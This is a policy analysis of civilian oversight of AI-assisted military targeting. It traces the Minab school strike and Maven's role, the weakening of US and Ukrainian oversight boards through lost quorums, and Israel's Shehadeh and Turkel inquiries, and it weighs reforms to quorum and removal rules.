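A Bloomberg investigation in September gave AI a larger role in the school strike. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes these findings, but it appeared in a partisan newsletter and its headline goes further than the reporting beneath it. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven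 had recommended the school site as a target. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg also found the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't show what information that person had.

These accounts are consistent if Maven took an old, incorrect entry from the intelligence database and moved it quickly towards a strike. "Recommended" could mean that, or it could mean that the software analysed new images and classified the building as military. The second would be a much more serious AI failure, but no public evidence supports it so far, and the outdated record is enough to explain the mistake. Militaries were bombing the wrong buildings because of outdated records long before they had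 AI. AI most likely contributed by letting officers approve so many targets in a day that fewer people rechecked each one.

### Who could have caught the error

Several American bodies had some responsibility for the targeting software, the target list or the protection of civilians. The table lists their powers and what is known about their condition. The staffing figures for the civilian-harm offices come from the House members' October letter.

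| Body | What it could do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Working Council | Help officials share problems and methods | Meeting again since August 2025, with no charter |
| CDAO's Responsible AI staff | Write guidance and assess systems | Three of ten posts filled in February 2026 |
| Barrier Removal Board | Waive requirements that are not in statute | Ordered in January 2026 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Help commands to prevent and learn from civilian harm | Seven staff, down from more than 30 |
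| Central Command's civilian-harm staff | Advise on where civilians are and how to avoid harming them | One full-time, down from more than ten |
| Military lawyers | Advise the commander on whether a strike is lawful | Hegseth dismissed the top army and air force lawyers in February 2025 |

None of these bodies has independent members, and none could have stopped the strike.

The civilian-harm offices came closest to having the right job. Their staff were meant to know where the schools and gymnasiums were, and when people gathered there. If Central Command's one remaining specialist had tried to check all 1,000 first-day targets in a 12-hour shift, each target would have got 43 seconds. Ten specialists could have spent about seven minutes on each, which is enough to look at a recent satellite image and notice a playground. The letter gives staffing figures for October, so there may have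 been more staff in February. Congress had required the department by law to have the Center of Excellence, which protected it from abolition and from the Barrier Removal Board, but officials still cut most of the staff.

More lawyers might have made little difference. A legal adviser works from the intelligence file, and if the file lists a building as part of a naval base, the adviser has little reason to object to it as a target. A good adviser would ask how old the file was, but it is not publicly known whether anyone asked that about Minab.

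The record had been wrong for about ten years when the missiles hit. This matters for the argument that war moves too fast for civilian review, because there was very little time to check the school on 28 February but plenty between 2016 and 2026. A board with access to the target list could have sampled a few hundred entries each year, compared them with current images and published the error rate, all without reviewing a live strike. It might not have found this school, but it would probably have found that the list had a problem.

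Such a board could also have changed the default. If CNN's sources are right, an old target stayed available unless someone acted on the warning. A stricter rule would suspend any target whose record had not been checked for, say, a year, until an analyst confirmed it against new evidence. A commander in a hurry could still override the suspension, but would have to sign for it. The Decoder describes a simpler aid that some targeting experts favour, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a human. Better software might well have saved the school in this case, but it would still need a rule about who may ignore the flag.

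Congress had the strongest formal powers but made limited use of them. Asked whether a person always approves strikes, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have "that kind of fidelity into it", according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. "My plate is full already," he added. "I'm not looking for detail like that."

### The September hearing and the proposed reforms

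The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that investigates human rights but does not write laws, held the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Its notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but no serving Pentagon official. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned that human approval alone may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The testimony was useful, but the people who could have answered questions about Maven did not attend.

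Most of the proposed legislation predates the hearing. Besides the bills from Coons, Reed, Schiff and Kelly, Just Security describes one from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would require proof that AI used in attacks makes no more errors than trained human operators. Another, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Just Security mainly objects that the bills rely on human judgement without saying how much time or information a person needs to exercise it. The bills also often don't specify who should do the testing, so the department could keep testing its own systems.

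A bipartisan House bill comes closer to addressing the problem at Minab. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the Defense Intelligence Agency's record was itself a non-AI source, and it was wrong. An officer could have met the requirement by checking Maven's recommendation against the same old entry. The bill would do more good if it also required the second source to be recent and separate from the data the software had used.

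By October, supporters of these ideas were still trying to get them into the annual defense bill, as the Center for American Progress did in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. GAO had recommended that the department give the Working Council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO still lists them as open.

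In its other responses, the Pentagon favoured more AI. It unveiled an initiative on AI agents after the Bloomberg report, according to The Decoder. Bot Mutiny reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and a study called Project Meridian, led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. At least two of the study's three leaders have industry ties, since Musk's company supplies Grok and Luckey founded Anduril.

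The war continued, and on 1 September an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak killed five civilians, including a four-year-old boy. The House members' October letter cites reports that an American weapon aimed at a nearby communications complex had missed. If so, the cause was different from the one at Minab, and a better target list would not have prevented it. The members gave Hegseth until 26 October to say when he would release the Minab findings and whether the investigating officer was independent of the operational chain of command. A week after that deadline, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the department about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

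## Boards that lost their quorum in Washington and Kyiv

None of the Pentagon bodies that might have caught the error at Minab had an independent member. Congress designed the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) so that its members, who hold no other government job, could examine secret programmes and tell the public what they found. The board reviews counterterrorism, mostly surveillance, and has no role in military targeting. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its four sitting members, which left it without a quorum.

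The same month, Ukraine's defence minister, Rustem Umerov, disabled the supervisory board of the agency that buys the country's weapons. Although the board does not oversee AI, it is a useful test because it was working under martial law and disagreed with a minister during a war.

### Access to secrets, but no veto

The American board grew out of the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted its early history in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Congress created the board in 2004 but put it inside the president's office, and the president could remove its members at will. The White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned over them.

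In 2007 Congress turned the board into an independent agency with five seats. The president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They may not hold another federal job while on the board, which excludes serving officers and intelligence analysts but not retired ones. Three members make a quorum. Congress also deleted the provision that members serve at the president's pleasure, but did not specify when a president could remove one.

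Unlike a limit on affiliated members, a party limit does not restrict members' ties to the intelligence services, but it means that a full board has at least two members with little political reason to protect the president.

Under *42 USC 2000ee*, PCLOB's founding law, when an agency wants to keep or extend a power, the board must consider whether the agency has shown that the need for the power is balanced with privacy and civil liberties, that there is adequate supervision, and that adequate guidelines confine the power's use. These tests put the burden of proof on the agency and would suit targeting software well. But the board has no veto, so the programme can continue even if the agency fails all of them.

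Members can see classified records but cannot issue subpoenas. A majority can ask the attorney general to subpoena someone outside the executive branch. An attorney general who refuses must tell the board why and notify the judiciary committees of Congress.

The board has still influenced people with power. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the board's conclusion that the law did not support the government's bulk collection of telephone records. Other courts have relied largely on its reports to describe secret surveillance procedures. A board that published similar reports on a targeting system could help courts and legislators in the same way, although judges are much more reluctant to rule on military operations than on domestic surveillance.

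This record explains why people have wanted to extend the board's work to AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended strengthening the board so that it could oversee AI used in counterterrorism. In 2024 two civil liberties lawyers, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, proposed the board as a model for overseeing AI across national security. Either proposal would require more engineers on the staff. Overseeing targeting in a conventional war would also require a wider remit, since bombing an Iranian naval base may not count as counterterrorism. The board would also need enough members to start a new project, and it has not had enough since January 2025.

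### The removals

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin (the chair), Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. LeBlanc and Felten refused. On 27 January the official told them that their positions had ended four days earlier. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's order, he was told that the email itself served as the presidential action. None of the messages gave a reason.

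Franklin's time on the board would have ended on 29 January anyway. If the president had waited, LeBlanc, Felten and the Republican member, Beth Williams, would have made up the quorum of three. Felten's term ended the same day as Franklin's, but the law would have let him stay for up to another year. The fifth seat had been vacant for years, according to Axios' *White House asks key government privacy watchdogs to resign* (2025), so after Franklin left, removing either LeBlanc or Felten would have left the board without a quorum.

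A hostile president can quickly disable a board by removing members, but slow appointments can also leave it without a quorum, as had already happened to this board once. Collins, then its only remaining member, described the departures to senators in *Responses to Questions for the Record*. The chair resigned in June 2016, one member's term expired that December, another member resigned in January 2017, and a fourth left in February when a term expired. The board then had a single member until September 2018.

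### What one member can do

Partly because of that experience, the members had adopted rules in October 2024 for working without a quorum. PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) lets staff continue projects that a full board had started, including by conducting interviews and requesting documents. Staff can publish a report if the remaining members unanimously approve and the report makes clear that no quorum voted for it. Members can testify to Congress and give advice in their own names.

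Without a quorum, nobody can issue advice or a report on behalf of the board, request a subpoena or submit the half-yearly report to Congress. Staff also may not ask the head of an agency for cooperation, so an agency risks less by delaying. If the last member left, staff could not publish any oversight reports.

The unanimity requirement made sense when two members might remain, because each could stop the other from speaking for both. When only one remains, the requirement gives that member sole control over what the staff may publish. LeBlanc said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams could issue a statement, but that it would not be an independent, bipartisan review.

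The rules were tested in April 2026, when Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also picks up some Americans' messages. LeBlanc and Felten had argued in court that a report on the programme was very unlikely to be finished in time without them. The staff did finish one, with Williams's approval, and concluded that the programme was still highly valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance.

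The staff also warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for Americans too rarely, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the document "a BethCLOB report". A board spokesperson replied that its staff were producing professional reports under rules that a full board had adopted.

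The staff followed the rules, and their conclusion may be correct, since Section 702 also had supporters when the board was full. But the board's founding law requires its regular reports to Congress to include minority views, which a board with one member cannot provide. The board's previous report on Section 702 included the views of LeBlanc and Felten. Readers in 2026 could not tell which of the staff's conclusions those two would have disputed if they had seen the same classified files.

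Williams, a former Justice Department official from Trump's first administration, published an article urging Congress to renew the law. She would probably have argued for renewal even if the board had been full. The staff have been critical on other subjects. A later report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources. Some reports were therefore still critical after the board lost its quorum, but the people best placed to object to an overly favourable report were gone.

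### Why the courts did not restore the board

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. In May, Reggie Walton, a federal trial judge, ruled in their favour and ordered the board to treat them as members again. Walton accepted that the law creating the board does not expressly limit removals, but concluded that the board's structure and function implied a limit. A board with fixed terms, a cap on members from one party and the job of checking the executive branch could hardly work if the president could dismiss any member who criticised that branch.

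On 1 July a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power of removal, and that this law had none. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit for bodies that decide cases, but the privacy board only analyses and advises. The judges also considered the argument that the removals had left the board without a quorum, but noted that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other agencies and had still refused to reinstate the dismissed members during the litigation.

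In October the D.C. Circuit put the appeal over Trump's privacy-board firings on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress may not restrict the president to removing the commission's members for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer give members of commissions that exercise executive power protection from removal without cause.

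The justices did not fully define executive power, but they held that an agency exercises it when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations or suing companies. The privacy board does neither, so its former members can argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them. They would still have to overcome the lack of any express protection from removal in the board's law.

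By November 2026 the case was back before the appeals court. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board's independence. That court has not settled how far *Slaughter* extends to small bodies. The same month, one of its panels was considering the removal of members from two obscure government boards, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. No ruling seems to have restored the privacy board's quorum by early December, more than 22 months after the removals.

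If Congress created a civilian board for targeting software, the members would have a stronger claim to protection from dismissal if the board only gave advice, as long as Congress wrote that protection into the law. A board that could refuse to approve a system would have more power over the armed forces, but its members would probably be easier to remove. Judges who insist that the president must control the Federal Trade Commission are unlikely to let a protected board overrule the commander in chief.

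### A supervisory board under martial law

Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency is a state enterprise that belongs to the defence ministry and buys weapons and ammunition. Scandals over military purchasing early in the full-scale war made Ukraine's allies eager to keep purchasing at some distance from the ministry, and NATO encouraged the change. The reform included a supervisory board, which was more like a company board than an ethics panel. Its duties included choosing the agency's head.

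The board had independent members and two representatives of the state: Taras Chmut, who ran Come Back Alive, a large charity that equips Ukrainian troops, and Yurii Dzhyhyr, a former deputy defence minister. In January 2025 the board voted unanimously to renew the contract of the agency's director, Maryna Bezrukova, for another year.

Umerov rejected the decision. On 24 January he announced that Arsen Zhumadilov, who ran the ministry's separate agency for food, fuel and clothing, would replace Bezrukova. He also recalled Chmut and Dzhyhyr, which left the board without a quorum. She and anti-corruption campaigners said the decision belonged to the board, while the ministry claimed the final say as the owner of her agency.

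Umerov's main reason was that the agency had failed to get ammunition to the front on time. He also complained that information about purchases had leaked, and compared the arms-buying process to Amazon, where everyone could see what was on sale. These complaints are serious in a war, because soldiers die when shells arrive late and Russia can put pressure on foreign suppliers once it learns their names. A minister who answers to parliament and the public for the army's supplies also has a fair claim to choose who buys them.

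But the board existed to judge that kind of complaint. Umerov could have given the members the delivery figures and asked them to vote again. By recalling two of them, he made sure nobody outside the ministry would decide whether Bezrukova was to blame for the delays or whether late funding and a world shortage of shells had caused them.

Chmut and Dzhyhyr also show that a board member's affiliation does not always predict their vote. Both represented the state, and one had been a deputy minister, yet they voted for a director whom the minister, Umerov, wanted to replace. Their defiance did him no harm because he had the power to recall them.

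Within days, ambassadors from the G7 countries called for a quick end to the dispute. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau, which is independent of the defence ministry, opened an inquiry into whether Umerov had abused his office. Zhumadilov nevertheless took over. Umerov left the ministry that July for another senior post. The government later moved to merge the two purchasing agencies to simplify supply, but this did not settle who could overrule a supervisory board.

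In July 2025 parliament passed a law that put the bureau and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutor's office under much closer control by the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. Protests broke out in several cities despite martial law, European governments objected, and parliament restored the two bodies' independence about nine days later. A body with public support and foreign backers can survive an attack on its independence in wartime, but a supervisory board that few voters have heard of would find it much harder to draw protesters, especially if most of its work were secret.

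### Who reviews Delta

The main Ukrainian system relevant here is Delta, a digital battlefield map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from units. Commanders use it to track the enemy and plan attacks. Software connected to it can recognise vehicles in drone footage, so at least part of Delta counts as an AI decision-support system. Ukraine's war data are also valuable for training other models, including those of the British forces that gained access in August 2026.

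The procurement board is not a model for checking any of this, and extending its remit would not have helped much. Delta began with volunteers and was developed inside the defence ministry, so the arms-buying agency did not choose it from products on the market. Deciding on a director's contract is also very different from judging whether software can tell a tank from a tractor.

No civilian board appears to have the power to approve Delta, limit its use or switch part of it off. Parliament's national security committee can question the ministry, and an elected civilian council at the ministry watches for corruption, but neither has the job of testing a model's error rates. Ukraine has joined Additional Protocol I, so on Buchan's reading of Article 36 it should carry out a legal review of software that helps its forces find targets. The ministry could do so in secret and without outsiders.

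Ukraine has strong reasons to move quickly. It is fighting an invasion on its own soil, and its units can often learn within hours whether the software was right. But they will learn much less about mistakes that kill civilians in occupied towns, where nobody can visit the site after a strike.

Sharing the data creates a separate gap in oversight. Suppose a British company trains a model on Ukrainian footage of armoured vehicles in open fields, and British forces later use it in a crowded city. The Ukrainian ministry has no reason to test the model there, and the company may know little about how Ukrainian soldiers labelled the footage. A review of the data-sharing agreement could require records of where each image came from and how its label was checked. Because that review would not delay any Ukrainian strikes, it is one of the easier jobs to give to civilians during the war.

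### Rules that would have blocked the removals

Trump and Umerov used similar powers on different kinds of members. In Washington, the president removed members of the opposing party and left one from his own. In Kyiv, the minister recalled the state's representatives, who had sided with the independents. So a rule that would have saved one board could have made things worse at the other.

| Rule | Effect in Washington | Effect in Kyiv | Main cost |
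|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Protects the three Democrats, if courts uphold it | Protects the state's representatives from recall | Harder to remove a careless or obstructive member |
| Members stay until replaced, even after dismissal | Keeps the quorum until the Senate confirms successors | Keeps the quorum until the minister names successors | The government must work with people it no longer trusts |
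| Quorum counted from members in office | Lets Williams act as the whole board | Lets the remaining independents act | A few members can decide for everyone |

Allowing removal only for cause is the most direct protection for board members, but in the United States it is now the least reliable. It also suits state representatives poorly, because members whom a minister cannot recall no longer represent the minister in any useful sense. It would be simpler to make them independent members. For independent members, the restriction is acceptable as long as "cause" includes leaking secrets and refusing to attend. A wartime government should be able to suspend a suspected leaker's access immediately, and a judge or parliamentary committee should then decide within a few weeks whether to end the membership.

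Rules that keep members in their seats until replacements arrive usually apply only to members whose terms have expired. The American board's law lets them stay for up to one extra year. Without that limit, the board would not have lost its quorum in 2017. Two of the four departures that Collins described were resignations and two were expired terms. If the two members with expired terms had stayed, the board would have had three members, the minimum for a quorum.

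Such a rule would not have stopped the removals of 2025 unless it also covered dismissed members. An American court might well strike down that broader rule, because the appeals judges in the LeBlanc case thought that forcing a president to work with officials he has removed seriously injured his authority. In Ukraine, a minister who can name a successor the same afternoon is delayed by only a few hours, and the board ends up with a quorum of more obedient members. The rule works best when somebody else, such as a parliament, has to approve the replacement. But this slows appointments, and the seat of a member who has died or fled the country stays empty in the meantime.

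Counting the quorum from members in office would have had opposite effects in the two cases. Ukraine's independents could have kept meeting after the state's representatives left, and defended their vote on Bezrukova. In Washington, Williams alone would have met the quorum. She could have opened new investigations, closed old ones and issued the April report in the name of the whole board, without a notice that it lacked a quorum. The fixed quorum of three at least made it clear to the report's readers that the board was short of members.

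Defining the quorum by the independent seats would be safer. A board could then act whenever most of those seats had members present, whether or not the state's representatives came. Umerov's recall would not then have stopped the board, provided that the independents stayed in office. The equivalent on a party-balanced board would be to require at least one member from outside the president's party. That would have prevented Williams from acting as the board, but it would not have got the board working again, because a quorum rule cannot restore critics whom the government has removed.

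The Congressional Research Service suggests that after *Slaughter* Congress could limit presidential control by setting quorum requirements or requiring more than a simple majority for decisions. It acknowledges that agencies might then act slowly or not at all. That risk could be acceptable for a regulator, because an agency that cannot meet cannot issue the regulations a president wants. It is much harder to accept for a watchdog without a veto, because a government can silence it by breaking its quorum.

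Governments would be much less tempted to leave a board without a quorum if the activity it oversees could not continue without one. Section 702 already expires unless Congress renews it. Congress could also have required a report from a board with a quorum before the programme continued past its expiry date, which would have given the president a strong reason to keep at least three members. Each approval of targeting software could lapse 60 days after the board lost its quorum. In Kyiv, the rules could have kept the director in post until a board with a quorum decided otherwise, while allowing the minister to suspend her for 30 days in an emergency.

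This is the strongest protection, but it also has the most serious drawback. Troops could lose a system that was working well if the Senate refused to confirm anyone, or if independent members resigned together to pressure the government. A government could reduce that risk by appointing security-cleared substitutes in advance to fill any vacant seat, though it would have to pay for and clear perhaps twice as many people. The substitutes would also need the same protection from removal as the members, or the government could dismiss both on the same day.

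## Israel's commission on the Shehadeh strike and later reviews

The boards in Washington and Kyiv lost their quorums because a government removed members. A government can avoid such a dispute by choosing reviewers with backgrounds in the services under review. In 2008 Israel's prime minister appointed two retired generals and a former intelligence official to examine the 2002 Shehadeh strike, which the air force had carried out with the help of intelligence officers. The commission reviewed only this bombing, years afterward, and the bombing did not involve AI. But Israel's Supreme Court had already said that such strikes need an independent examination, so the commission shows what kind of review a government at war was willing to offer in response.

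### A one-ton bomb in Gaza City

On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in a crowded part of Gaza City. It killed Salah Shehadeh, the leader of the military wing of the Palestinian group Hamas, along with his wife, his 15-year-old daughter, an aide and people in the buildings next door. The Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, an official summary of the commission's report, gives 13 civilian deaths. Krebs's *‘Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell’* gives 14 deaths besides Shehadeh's, which is consistent with the official figure if the aide is excluded. Al Mezan (2011), a human rights organisation in Gaza, counted 13 others in all, including eight children and a two-month-old baby. About 150 people were injured.

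Hamas had carried out most of the attacks that killed hundreds of Israelis after 2000, and Shehadeh helped plan them. The Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet), the domestic intelligence service, classified him as a target. He changed houses often, and planners rejected a ground operation as too dangerous for soldiers and bystanders. They twice called off an air strike because his daughter was in the house.

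The attorney general and the chief military prosecutor saw no grounds for a criminal investigation. In 2003 Yesh Gvul, a left-wing Israeli protest movement, asked the Supreme Court to order a criminal investigation into the conduct of the air force commander, the chief of the general staff, the defence minister and the prime minister.

### What the court required in 2006

While that petition was pending, the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the whole policy of killing suspected militants. Its December 2006 decision, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, is the leading judgment on the subject. The court rejected the government's argument that the policy was not a matter for judges, and held that targeted killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful, so each one has to be judged separately.

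Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, treated members of militant groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it set four conditions for attacking them. The army must have strong and convincing information about who the person is and what they do, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill someone it could arrest without undue risk to soldiers. A thorough and independent investigation must follow each attack, examining whether the army identified the right person and the circumstances of the strike. The expected harm to bystanders must not be out of proportion to the military advantage.

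The judges also wanted courts to be able to review the examining committee's decisions in appropriate cases, to keep the committee working properly. For purely military decisions, the courts would ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made them. The judges did not specify who should sit on the committee, who should choose its members or how soon it had to report, which left the government a great deal of discretion.

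### Two generals and an intelligence officer

At the court's prompting, the state agreed to an inquiry into the Shehadeh strike, and the petitioners agreed to what the ministry's summary calls an "external and objective committee". Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appointed the committee on 23 January 2008. Its chair was Tzvi Inbar, a retired brigadier general and former Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer. The other members were Yitzhak Eitan, a retired major general, and Yitzhak Dar, formerly of the Security Agency.

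All three had left their services, so whether they count as affiliated depends on how recently they served. Eitan is the clearest case, because he was to judge the decisions of people who had very recently been his colleagues. He led Central Command, the army's headquarters for the West Bank, during the Israeli offensive there in the spring of 2002, a few months before the strike.

The petitioners objected that the panel was too "military oriented". In 2008 the court dismissed both this complaint and the petition for a criminal investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Court rejects probe into killing of Hamas leader*. Dorit Beinisch, then president of the court, called the petitioners' lack of trust in the members "baseless". Beinisch had also joined the 2006 judgment, so the ruling shows how little the court required in practice for a panel to count as "independent". Former officers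 could review their old service unless someone showed a more specific conflict.

Inbar died in August 2009, before the commission had finished. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then appointed Tova Strasberg-Cohen, a retired Supreme Court judge, as chair. This gave the commission a chair from outside the security services, but the other two members could still outvote her.

The Turkel Commission's *Israel’s Mechanisms for Examining and Investigating Complaints and Claims of Violations* (2013), the report of a later inquiry, sets out the kinds of inquiry that Israel could have used:

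| Kind of inquiry | Who chooses the members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| State commission of inquiry | President of the Supreme Court, after the government decides to hold one | Set by statute |
| Government commission of examination | A minister | Some of those of a state commission, if a retired judge is chair and the government agrees |
| Commission of assessment | The government or a minister | None in statute |
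| Parliamentary committee of inquiry | Parliament, which must include parties outside the government | Set by parliament |

The Turkel Commission names only two government commissions of examination that had dealt with alleged violations of the law of war. The Shehadeh commission is not one of them, so it probably had no statutory power to compel witnesses to appear. It could recommend punitive or legal measures against those involved, as Ynet's *Commission to probe Shehada assassination* (2008) reported, but only to the heads of the Security Agency and the armed forces. The state prosecution said from the outset that setting up the commission did not imply that anyone would face charges.

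### What the commission found

The commission's members heard testimony from senior political and security officials and saw secret material. They also invited representatives of the people harmed, who refused to appear, so the testimony came overwhelmingly from the side that had planned the strike. On 27 February 2011, more than three years after their appointment and eight and a half years after the bombing, the members submitted a classified report and a shorter public version.

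The commission found that Shehadeh was a lawful target and that the harm to civilians was disproportionate in hindsight. Most of the officials involved testified that they would have cancelled the operation had they known what it would do. Most of the civilians died in a garage and huts beside the house, and the intelligence about who was there was patchy and inconsistent. The Security Agency had spent a long time gathering information on Shehadeh but only a few days on the neighbours. Planners also feared that a closer look at the area would give the operation away. The commission concluded that the planners had put too much weight on killing Shehadeh and too little on the risk to everyone else, for reasons that "may explain the failure, but not justify it".

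The public version also disclosed that the deputy director of the Security Agency and the deputy chief of the general staff were among those who voiced objections, reservations or hesitations about the plan. Officers from the army's Intelligence Division testified that they had not been properly involved.

The commission nevertheless ruled out any suspicion of a crime and recommended no measures against anyone. Its main reason was that the law of war judges an attack by the harm the commander expected, and the commission accepted that the decision-makers had expected proportionate harm. It also cited as reasons that many years had passed and that the chief of the general staff and the Security Agency's director had since left their posts.

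The commission's recommendations dealt with procedure. It said the Security Agency should collect more information about bystanders and tell everyone involved what it does not know. It also said ministers should hear about serious disagreements among senior officials. Finally, it called for a transcript of every discussion that leads to a targeted killing, to be kept until any external committee has examined the operation.

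Most of this would apply well to targeting software. A system can hold thousands of data points about one man's phone and almost nothing about the family next door, and a high confidence score for the man can hide that gap. Requiring the software to display missing information as prominently as its recommendation would address the mistake that killed most of the people around Shehadeh.

But the commission allowed officials to shorten or depart from the procedures under pressure of time and circumstance, as long as they respect the essence of the law. It did not require a named official to authorise the departure. Time pressure was one of the causes of the intelligence failure in 2002, so the exception would apply when the safeguards are most needed.

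### Did the work need insiders?

Yesh Gvul called the report a whitewash and vowed to return to court, according to Friedman's *'Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel'*. The objection to the panel's members rests on capture theory. Defenders of such a panel reply that outsiders would not know which questions to ask, and that secretive officials will talk more freely to people who have done their job.

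The findings partly support both sides. A commission trying to protect former colleagues would be unlikely to have called the deaths disproportionate or revealed that two deputy heads were among the doubters. Its members' experience in the agencies probably helped them write the detailed, critical account of how information got lost between them.

The objection has more force on personal responsibility, where every conclusion favoured the officials. One key question is whether a commander who knows that the information about bystanders is poor may rely on a low estimate of how many will die. The commission treated the estimate as an honest mistake. A panel with fewer ties to the planners might have looked harder at the decision to go ahead without finding out more, since those involved knew that the neighbouring buildings could be occupied. But it might also have reached the same result,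 since the attorney general, a civilian, had refused to open a criminal case, and a retired judge chaired the commission when it finished.

Counting the delay in the officials' favour is much harder to defend, because the authorities had refused an investigation for years before they agreed to the commission. A deadline for starting a review would prevent officials from benefiting from such a delay.

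Writing in 2015 for the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem, Krebs puts more of the blame on secrecy. Krebs argues that when the evidence and the criteria for choosing targets stay secret, due process is reduced to phrases such as "imminent threat", which affects the investigators' reasoning as well as what the public learns. Krebs wants an independent body that can investigate senior policymakers as well as the people who carry out operations. Secrecy alone doesn't justify filling a panel with insiders, though, because a government can give a judge or an engineer a clearance, as Israel's did for Strasberg-Cohen.

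### The Turkel Commission on independence

Israel set up the Turkel Commission after its naval forces killed activists on 31 May 2010 aboard a flotilla trying to reach Gaza. Its original mandate covered that incident and whether Israel's system for investigating alleged violations of the law of war met the country's obligations under international law. Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court judge, chaired it. The foreign observers, who attended every meeting, were David Trimble, a Northern Irish politician and Nobel peace laureate, and a Canadian military lawyer who was later replaced by an Australian law professor. They had access to all the material but could not vote. Trimble wrote that lacking a vote made little difference because the chair sought consensus and the commission never voted.

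The Turkel Commission's 2013 report accepts that a commission set up by the government can be independent if its terms of reference guarantee its independence and its members have no conflict of interest. The report also says the government should appoint people with relevant knowledge and give them access to all the evidence. It therefore treats expertise and independence as separate requirements, and a panel must meet both. The Shehadeh commission as first formed easily met the requirement for expertise, but it met the one for independence only on a generous reading.

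The Security Agency's system for handling complaints about interrogations suggests that an insider may not even have the expertise to investigate their own service, though interrogation is very different from targeting. Since 1992 an agency employee had examined complaints from people the agency had interrogated. By 2011 there had been more than 700 complaints, according to an Israeli group that campaigns against torture, and the Turkel Commission's material showed that none had led to a criminal investigation. The agency's head said that some prisoners invented abuse to avoid looking like collaborators. But when the State Attorney's Office reviewed a sample of files in 2007, it found the examiner "very limited in his skills as an investigator" and too slow. In 2010 the attorney general decided to move the post to the Justice Ministry. By February 2013 this had not happened, and the Turkel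 Commission recommended giving the work to the ministry's department for investigating police officers.

External investigators face problems too. An inquiry in the 1980s exposed a culture at the agency of refusing to cooperate with them, and a later audit found that some staff were still lying to them. In response, the Turkel Commission recommended recording interrogations on video, a safeguard that works whether the reviewers are internal or external.

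The commission also found that the army was not giving its lawyers the records they needed. Since 2005, commanders had had to send the Military Advocate General a form within 48 hours whenever soldiers killed or injured a Palestinian not involved in fighting. When the commission asked for completed forms, officials replied that there were none. In one sampled case, a military doctor had confirmed a man's death straight after the incident in July 2010, but the file dated from December, after the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem had sent a letter.

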